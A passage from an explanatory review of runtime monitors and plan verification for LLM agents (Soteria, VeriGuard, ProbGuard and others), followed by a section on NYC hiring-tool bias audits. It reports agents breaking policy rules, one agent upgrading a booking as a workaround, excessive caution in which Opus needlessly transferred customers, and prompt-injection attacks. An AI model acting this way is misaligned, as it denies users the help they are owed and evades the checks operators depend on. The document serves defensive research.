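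Dantas and colleagues also gave a "very low" rating to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance, which is based on Agent-C and AgentSpec. They did not mark it down for conflicting results, although Kamath and colleagues measured AgentSpec's conformance at between 65% and 86% on ordinary tau-bench tasks. The rating fits Agent-C's conformance figure poorly, because that result follows from the system's design and further studies are unlikely to change it. It fits Agent-C's effect on safe success much better. Kamath and colleagues' comparison of Agent-C with DynaGuard is the most relevant evidence on whether formal rules work better than a prompted guard. It used the same agents and tasks for both systems, but Kamath and colleagues had built one of them.

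## Verifying workflows and plans before the agent acts

A monitor that blocks a forbidden call can't undo earlier calls, which may already have left the agent with no permitted way to finish its task. Developers can find some of these problems before the agent acts. Although the model itself is a black box, they can check the code that sets the allowed order of steps, and they can have the agent write a plan and check it before the agent calls any tool. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the most important open problems in their review.

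### Checking the developer's workflow

Many developers build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph or CrewAI, which represent the agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a language model call, a tool call or a person's approval, and each arrow shows which step may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from four frameworks and checks it without running the agent.

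In one AgentProof example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal ones, drafts replies and sends them. The developer has added a drafting step for normal emails but forgotten to connect it to the sending step, so the agent would draft those replies without sending them. A runtime monitor would detect the fault only when a normal email arrived. AgentProof checks every path through the workflow before the agent runs and reports the one that ends at the drafting step.

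AgentProof can also check whether an agent can bypass human approval. It removes every approval step from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments. The main test used a weaker rule, which only required the graph to contain an approval step somewhere. Ten of the 18 workflows failed it, and five had structural faults such as dead ends.

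Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included typical faults, so these numbers don't show how common the faults are in real products. They also accept that some low-risk workflows don't need human approval. Judging by the precision they report, only three of the ten failures were clear-cut. For LangGraph, the program recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss an approval step called `manager_review` and might mistake a step called `humanize_text` for one.

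The graph shows which steps can follow each other but not whether each step produces what the next one needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check this too, assuming that the model carries out every step correctly. On programming tasks and questions about AI papers, workflows that passed the check did about 12% better on average than those that failed.

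### A plan that skips a check

A developer can't draw a graph for every request a customer might make, so many agents choose their own steps. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposes that the model write out its steps as a small program, which a verifier checks before anything runs. The verifier can still approve a harmful plan if the specification is incomplete. In his example, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent plans to delete every text file in the folder. The plan passes if the specification only requires the two files to be gone at the end, so the specification must also require all other files to stay unchanged.

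He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, built a system of this kind and tested it on customer service. One of its rules comes from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to tau-bench. If a customer has already flown any part of a trip, the agent can't cancel it and must transfer the customer to a member of staff. In simplified form, the formula is:

```
for all calls c to cancel_reservation:
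    there is an earlier call d to no_flown such that
        d checked the same reservation as c
        and d returned true
```

The tool `no_flown` returns true if the customer hasn't yet taken any of the flights. Now suppose that a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent writes this plan:

```
LOOKUP:       booking = get_reservation(id), go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(booking.created), go to CHECK_RULES
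CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24, go to CANCEL
              otherwise, go to NOT_PERMITTED
CANCEL:       cancel_reservation(id), go to DONE
```

The plan applies another of the airline's rules, which allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. But if a customer booked in the morning, flew at noon and asked to cancel in the evening, the agent would cancel a trip the customer had partly taken.

The verifier follows both branches of the plan and lists the calls along each. The branch that ends at NOT_PERMITTED contains no cancellation, so it satisfies the formula. The branch that ends at DONE contains a cancellation without the earlier call to `no_flown` that the formula requires. The verifier rejects the plan and reports which formula failed, and the model writes a new plan with the missing check. A plan that called `no_flown` but ignored the result would also fail, because the verifier also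 checks the case in which the tool returns false.

All this happens before the agent looks up the booking, so the plan has to be right whatever the booking contains.

### Contracts, dead ends and policy rules

The verifier doesn't run the tools, so it needs a description of each one, called a tool contract. The contract states what must be true before a call (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees afterwards (the postcondition). For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition might be that the tool returns a confirmation number.

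Soteria uses the contracts to work out what the agent will know at each point in the plan. At CANCEL, for example, it will have the booking details and know that the booking is at most 24 hours old. The verifier, a program called Dafny, then checks three things:

- *Tool contracts.* What the agent knows before each call must guarantee the call's precondition.
- *Progress.* The agent must be able to reach every step and must always have a next step until it finishes. If the plan had one branch for less than 24 hours and another for more than 24, it would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.
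- *Policy.* Every path through the plan must satisfy every formula.

Dafny can check every path because a plan is short and Soteria doesn't allow it to loop back to an earlier step. The proof assumes that the contracts are accurate, so if `no_flown` sometimes returned true for a trip already under way, the plan would still pass.

Soteria has a library of already verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier then looks only at the sub-plan's contract. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted attempts when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

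With this shortcut, if a rule concerns the order of two calls in different sub-plans, the verifier will miss a violation unless the contracts mention those calls.

### Following the plan and recovering from a block

The agent may not follow its plan, since the same unpredictable model carries it out. Also, if no plan passes after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove. Soteria therefore also checks every call with a runtime monitor. Like Agent-C, the monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, but it searches the recorded calls directly, without a solver. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's contract and aborts the task if they disagree, because the proof no longer applies.

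If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to call `no_flown` first. The agent can also see the rest of its plan, which gets shorter as results arrive. For instance, once the agent learns that a booking is 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears.

The agent may still make calls outside the plan, as long as they don't break a rule. For example, if a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks about another, the agent can look it up. For high-stakes work, Soteria has a strict mode that accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that isn't in them.

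Plans are especially useful for required follow-up actions. One of Soteria's rules is that after writing a file, the agent must read it back to check it:

```
for all calls c to write_file:
    there is a later call d to read_file for the same file
```

This rule requires a read, and blocking calls can't force an agent to make one, just as blocking couldn't make an agent close its files under Agent-C. Soteria checks beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes the read, and the remaining plan then serves as a reminder to the agent. If the agent still skips the read, the monitor detects this only at the end of the task.

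### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as managing files and editing documents. They used four models, all since surpassed by newer ones. They compared Soteria with an agent with no guardrail, an LLM judge that checked each call (NeMo Guardrails), and two other rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

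With Soteria, conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark. No alternative exceeded 93%. The table compares Soteria's safe success rate with that of the best alternative for each model:

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
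| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

The largest gain, for Opus on the retail tasks, came mostly from reducing excessive caution rather than preventing violations. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 53.5% of these tasks, and violations reduced its safe success rate by only seven percentage points. In 23 tasks, it transferred the customer to a member of staff instead of making the required change. In one of these, it had already correctly identified the customer, the order and the replacement product. With a plan that stated which change to make and when, Opus made the change every time one was needed.

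The Toolathlon results are less flattering. These are the numbers of tasks completed, out of 43:

| Model | No guardrail, all | No guardrail, without violations | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

Soteria does better than unguarded Opus if only tasks without violations count. But many of the violations were omissions, such as not reading a file back, and a user who only wanted a correct file would have been better off with unguarded Opus. The conclusion by He and colleagues that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" fits the customer-service tasks better than these.

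Soteria also costs more in conversations, because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus, the average airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it, and the average retail task cost $0.64 and $0.37. Dividing by the safe success rate gives the cost per safely completed task, which is a fairer comparison. That cost was about $0.90 with Soteria and $0.61 without it on airline tasks, but $0.71 with Soteria and $0.80 without it on retail tasks. On Toolathlon, where the agent needs only one plan per task, Soteria cut the average cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

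### How much the proof contributes

To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, the team added them one at a time on the airline tasks. The table shows the safe success rate:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan and no monitor | 34% | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 60% | 62% |

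Verifying the plan made almost no difference to the success rate, which rose from 44% to 46%, or one task out of 50. Verification reduced violations slightly, from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini.

The monitor made the largest difference. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both with and without it, but with the monitor, none of the completed tasks involved a violation. Blocking therefore didn't lower this agent's completion rate, though the verifier-tax study gave some reason to fear it would. Many of the violations were probably omitted checks, which an agent can easily correct when the monitor identifies the missing call.

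The team didn't test an unverified plan together with the monitor, so the proof's contribution to the finished system is unknown. They also ran this experiment only with two of the smaller models and not on the retail tasks, where Opus improved most.

Soteria and AgentSpec are closer in performance than the main results suggest. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria's average safe success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. To save money, the team allowed three retries for each plan instead of eight, which may have lowered Soteria's rate.

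AgentSpec's violations are also puzzling. The team had translated Soteria's formulas into AgentSpec's format, and AgentSpec's conditions can check the whole history, so it should have been able to block any call that lacked a required earlier step. The translation may have left out some rules.

### What 100% conformance leaves out

As with Agent-C, full conformance follows from the design. Whether the agent followed the airline's policy depends on how well the formulas match it. Some of them are looser than the text in *τ²-Bench*:

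| Written policy | What the formulas allow |
|---|---|
| A customer with insurance may cancel for a reason that the insurance covers | Any customer with insurance may cancel |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | Either amount in either case |
| The customer must confirm a change before the agent makes it | No formula covers this |

An agent could therefore pay twice the correct compensation for a delay and still count as conforming. The confirmation rule is missing because customers confirm changes during the conversation, and Soteria's trace contains only tool calls.

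Other formulas are stricter than the policy. The policy requires the agent to establish that the customer hasn't flown, but doesn't say how. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the benchmark's airline tools, and none of them checks for flown flights, so He and colleagues seem to have added `no_flown` themselves. Every agent in their comparison had the tool, but an agent that worked out the answer from the flight dates instead of calling it would have followed the policy and still been counted as breaking it. The comparison may therefore overstate how often the alternatives broke the policy.

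One task shows how hard it can be to say what the policy permits. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and an unguarded agent upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formula only requires a lookup showing business class before the cancellation, so an agent that looked up the reservation again after the upgrade would satisfy it. The benchmark gave the unguarded agent full credit, so the task's writers evidently expected the upgrade.

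Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on ambiguous policy text. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade from basic economy, and it doesn't specify whether they may upgrade and then change the flight. The benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 tasks, including all seven of these. Its new instructions for individual tasks settle the upgrade question, allowing an upgrade followed by a change in one task and refusing it in another. An 88% success rate on the older version therefore partly measures whether the agent read the policy the same way as whoever wrote the expected answers.

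He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. An airline should also fix formulas it finds to be wrong. But the team then reported results on the same tasks that had revealed the mistakes. New tasks would have shown how well the formulas handle requests that nobody had examined.

Each set of formulas took only a few hours to produce, with 24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the researchers then checked them against the policy clause by clause. A firm can't skip this review, because language models still mistranslate many rules with exceptions. Careful reviewers also miss errors, as the loose compensation formula shows.

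### Proving the guard instead of the plan

Another approach is to verify a program that checks the agent's actions, rather than verify the agent's plan. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a security request into a short Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions that the function must meet. The system tests the function, and a verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that it meets the conditions. Once the agent is running, the function checks each action before it takes effect.

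The VeriGuard paper tests its defence against attacks such as hidden instructions in the data that an agent reads. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of the attacks succeeded. With VeriGuard, none did, and the agent completed 63.3% of its ordinary tasks. A plain LLM judge also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

Much of this difference may come from what happens after a block. When VeriGuard simply blocked the forbidden action, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks. The higher figure came from stopping only the suspicious tool call and telling the agent which rule it had broken, so it could plan again. A warning without a block kept task success almost as high, but 11.9% of attacks got through.

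The proof had no measurable effect on the attacks, since their success rate had already fallen to zero before the team added that step. A proof could still catch a fault that the tests missed. But it covers only the function, and a language model writes the conditions and extracts the function's inputs from the agent's messages. The instructions that Miculicich and colleagues give their model unintentionally include an example of this risk. A sample request to email two people gives an address for one and only a name for the other, but the sample answer supplies an address for both. A function that forbids emails to outsiders could be provably correct and still approve the message, because it would be checking an address that the language model had made up.

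## Predicting violations and stepping in early

An AI system can break a rule without taking any forbidden action, which leaves a monitor nothing to block. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) describes a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot puts water on to boil, then its owner asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. It is allowed to turn on the stove and to walk to the porch. It breaks the rule when the ten minutes run out, and at that moment there is no action for a monitor to stop. The monitor has to step in earlier, while the robot still has time to get back to the kitchen.

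An ordinary monitor gives the verdict "undecided" whether the robot is standing at the stove or has been outside for nine minutes. A predictive monitor also estimates how likely a violation is. It can base the estimate on what the agent's model would do next or on records of what the agent has done.

### Sampling the agent's next steps

Alamdari and colleagues use the first approach in a version of TRAC that predicts violations. Before each step, the program has the agent's model write several possible continuations, each a few steps long. It labels the steps in each continuation, runs the rule's monitor on them, and calculates the share of continuations that contain a violation. If that share reaches a chosen threshold, the program intervenes.

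Suppose that a shop's agent has a customer's card details and must not ship before payment. Five samples of three steps might look like this:

| Sample | Next three actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | charge the card, wait, wait | undecided |
| 2 | check the stock, charge the card, wait | undecided |
| 3 | ship, charge the card, send a receipt | violated |
| 4 | charge the card, ship, send a receipt | violated |
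| 5 | charge the card, email the customer, wait | undecided |

Two of the five samples contain a violation, so the estimated risk is 0.4, and a program with a threshold of 0.3 would intervene. But the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5), or about 0.22, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.05 to 0.85. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 samples, or 288 imagined steps for every real one. If the true risk is 0.1, all five samples will contain no violation 59% of the time, although the program samples again at the next step, when the violation may be closer.

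The fourth sample may not be a real violation, because the payment service might approve the charge before the agent ships. TRAC can't account for this because it gives the model empty inputs for the imagined steps, so no approval ever arrives. This limitation matters less for rules that concern only the agent's own actions. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests using a language model to propose likely events as well, such as a car braking for a pedestrian, and running a formal monitor on the result.

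The samples are also more random than the agent's real actions. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, the model chose its real actions at a temperature of 0.2 and the imagined ones at 0.8, where a higher temperature makes choices more random. The higher setting gives more varied samples, but the share of violations among them no longer estimates how likely the real agent is to commit one.

### Three interventions

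Alamdari and colleagues tested three responses to a predicted violation:

- *Resampling.* The model proposes five actions, and the program picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Reminding.* The program adds the part of the rule that still applies, in plain English, to the model's prompt and tells it to double-check.
- *Switching.* A second copy of the model chooses the next action. Its prompt contains the rules and the agent's past actions but not the task, so it has no reason to cut corners.

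None of these guarantees compliance, because the new action goes ahead even if it also breaks a rule.

The experiments used easier versions of the logistics and cooking environments from the auditing tests, and a new task in the science lab. The logistics agent had to deliver five packages instead of 20. In the lab, the agent had to mix paints to make a target colour under eight rules, one of which banned touching the yellow paint. The agents saw the rules at every step. The team ran each method 40 times in each environment and predicted three steps ahead.

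For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate. The team plotted the rates without giving numbers. Task reward, which measured progress such as packages delivered, stayed about the same.

For any one combination, an improvement from at least one of the three interventions is weak evidence that they work, because at least one would beat the baseline by luck about three times in four even if none had any effect. The result is more convincing because it held for every combination, but a firm would still have to find out which intervention suits its agent. The experiment also had no control in which the program intervened at random moments or at every step, so the reminders might have worked just as well without any predictions.

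### A Markov chain learned from past runs

ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, comes from the group behind LawBreaker and AgentSpec. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and treats each combination of answers as a state. It counts how often one state followed another in past runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

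Consider a chain with three states:

- *Away:* the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen.
- *Finished:* dinner is done and the stove is off.
- *Unsafe:* the robot has been away for too long.

Suppose that the records contain 100 steps that began in "away". The robot was still away after 50 of them, finished after 40 and unsafe after 10. Let x be the probability that a robot in "away" eventually becomes unsafe. It either does so at the next step or stays away and faces the same risk again, so

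`x = 0.1 + 0.5x`

which gives x = 0.2. The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.8. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold, so it would act at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.7. For larger chains, a model checker does the calculation.

If the records contained no violations, the risk estimated from these counts would be zero. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one imaginary observation of every physically possible transition. With 50 steps that stayed in "away", 50 that led to "finished" and none that led to "unsafe", the estimated risk would then be about 2%.

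The estimated risk depends on how the states are defined. In this chain, a robot that left a minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are both "away", so both have a risk of 20%. The facts that ProbGuard tracks in its own stove example don't distinguish these two cases either. A developer could split the state in two, but each half would then have fewer observations. For traffic rules with a deadline, ProbGuard does include the remaining time in the state.

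### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues calculate how many past runs the chain needs for its estimates to be "probably approximately correct". In their example, this means 95% confidence that the estimated risk is within ten percentage points of the true risk, so an estimate of 20% would put the true risk between 10% and 30% with that confidence.

The "true" risk here is the risk in a perfect Markov chain with the same states. If the states leave out something important, such as how long the robot has been away, more runs won't correct the resulting error. The guarantee also assumes that the agent still behaves as it did in the recorded runs.

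For the household tasks, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, the team used a less demanding guarantee that omits the imaginary observations and requires 185 to 1,016 runs. They used 30 runs for each household task or driving scenario, which they acknowledge is too few for either guarantee to apply to their results.

### Warnings on the road

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo in seven scenarios that ended in a violation or a crash, and compared it with REDriver, the group's earlier program for correcting Apollo's route. The table shows how many seconds before the violation each program gave its first warning:

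| Rule | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | ProbGuard, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, scenario 3 | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| No collision, scenario 1 | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| No collision, scenario 2 | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
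| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard gave 38.66 seconds of warning, but it also raised an alarm in every safe drive in the test. A program that raised an alarm at the start of every drive would have warned even earlier, so the warning time alone doesn't show that ProbGuard can predict violations. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 75% of the safe drives.

Only the threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms. At that threshold, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of them came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes. ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues don't report how many false alarms REDriver raised, so the table isn't enough to judge which program is better.

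### Fewer unsafe actions in the household

In the household tests, a GPT-4o-mini agent carried out simulated tasks, and ProbGuard either halted a risky run or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
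| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The paper's headline figure, a 65.37% cut in unsafe behaviour, is the drop from 40.63% to 14.07% in the last row. About one run in seven was therefore still unsafe with the warnings. Dantas and colleagues cite the figure to support their view that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they note that monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

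Without a monitor, the two rates add up to 100%, so every run seems to have ended in either a completed task or unsafe behaviour. With warnings, the agent avoided unsafe behaviour but didn't complete the task in 38% of runs. With halting at 0.9, this happened in 87% of runs.

### Updating the model while the agent works

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning while the agent runs. AgentGuard builds a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result, and a model checker repeatedly calculates quantities such as the highest possible chance of success. In Koohestani's example, an agent repairs software. If the expected number of further steps becomes very large, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard can stop it. But the highest possible chance of success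 assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, so it may be much higher than the agent's actual chance. AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have to define its states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of whether it makes agents safer.

### When the past is a poor guide

Sampling reflects the agent's current instructions and situation, but it takes a lot of computation. Five samples of three steps add 15 imagined steps to every real one, or 300 over a 20-step task, and the program also has to label them. Three steps may also be too few, for example if the robot's ten minutes last for 20 steps. A learned chain can look much further ahead, and looking up ProbGuard's stored results takes less than 50 milliseconds in the household tests. But the chain may no longer be accurate if the firm changes the model, the prompt or the kind of task, or once successful warnings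 change the agent's behaviour.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, used 357 runs of office and programming tasks to test how well a Markov chain describes agents. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. Predictions of the next state were correct 75.3% of the time when based on the current state and 83.6% when based on the last three. However, a monitor that used the last two states performed exactly as well as one that used only the current state.

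The type of task mattered much more. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest of five risk levels had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. A chain learned from one type of task would give badly wrong predictions for another, so Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain for each type.

The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations in the test runs, with false alarms in 11.8% of the safe ones. But the type of task alone predicts violations about as well. Agents committed violations in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before the agent started would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. Some of the violations may also not be real, because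 the labels depend mainly on which tools and files an agent used. An agent that removed the private details from an email before sending it could still be labeled as having leaked them.

### Asking a language model for a forecast

A developer can also ask a language model directly what an action will lead to. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this ability by giving models only the early part of each of 1,000 records of behaviour, before anything openly unethical has happened.

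Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested agents whose actions had to pass such a forecast. On office tasks, the safety score rose for all four models, with GPT-5.6-Terra's rising from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100. But the share of household tasks confirmed as safely completed fell for three of the four. With the forecasts, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Several forecasting models missed many more risks when they predicted further ahead.

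Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanations in the forecasts with irrelevant text. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the task completion score fell by 10.5. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains. The same could be true of the reminders in the TRAC experiment, which makes its missing control more important.

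### The price of a false alarm

An intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the net effect as

`change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d`

Intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d), where p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

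In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent in the pilot failed 89% of the time, and intervention raised its success rate slightly. The figure for d is rough because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention. On a question-answering test, intervention lowered another agent's success rate from 64% to 38% because the agent coped badly with being interrupted. The program that predicted failures was very accurate. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time.

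Failure in this formula means an unfinished task. A violation can be far worse, so a firm may accept several unfinished tasks to prevent one violation. In ProbGuard's household tests, the agent completed 44 fewer tasks for every 100 unsafe runs prevented when it was warned, and 129 fewer when it was halted at the same threshold.

The rarer violations are, the more false alarms a monitor raises for each one it catches. The household agent was unsafe in 41% of its runs, and a product that bad would probably never reach customers. Suppose instead that an agent breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000. Over 100,000 tasks, a monitor with the detection and false-alarm rates that Dhodapkar and Pishori report would catch about 95 of the 100 violations and raise nearly 11,800 false alarms, or more than 120 for each violation caught. If every alarm halted the agent or called a member of staff, few firms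 would keep using the monitor.

False alarms do less harm if a forecast triggers only a mild response and blocking is left to an exact monitor such as Agent-C, which stops a call only when it would certainly break a rule. No call is certain to break the stove rule, but the mild response could be to turn off the stove before going to the porch, so that a false alarm would only delay dinner.

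## Measuring bias in hiring tools under New York City law

To show that a hiring tool is biased against women, an auditor has to compare how often it selects women and men across many applications, since the tool may have a good reason to reject any one woman. New York City has required this comparison since July 2023 under Local Law 144. Employers can't use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law specifies which number the auditor must report, which prevents disputes like the one over COMPAS, where each side used its own measure.

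### The impact ratio

That number is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 12 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the women's impact ratio is

`0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6`

The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability.

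Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. Under the 80% rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.1 as long as the employer publishes the figure. But other discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that the required measures don't reflect how employers use the tools. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews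 is 0.11.

Auditors didn't always calculate the ratio the same way, either. By definition, it compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the 116 audits they collected, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used as the basis for comparison.

### Whose data, and which tools

The data normally come from the employer's past use of the tool. An auditor may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor can use "test data" from elsewhere. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports did so. Some of those reports used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool.

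The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, therefore needs an audit, but not if it weights all three equally and never uses the score to overrule the others. Employers using the same tool can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

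### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much job seekers could learn from disclosures under the law. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

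These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, whose larger collection runs to November 2024, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

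There is some evidence that employers held back the worst results. In a companion study, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits. Wright and colleagues report that some of the auditors believed many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall short of the 80% rule. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This could be a rational choice, since a discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

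Even the published ratios may be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing from the data, and all of them could belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between

`selected / (applied + x)` and `(selected + x) / (applied + x)`

Suppose another 50 people in the example applied without stating their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be from 12/150 to 62/150, or 8% to 41%. With the men's rate still at 20%, the impact ratio could be from 0.4 to 2.1.

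By this method, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

### Two reviews of the same companies

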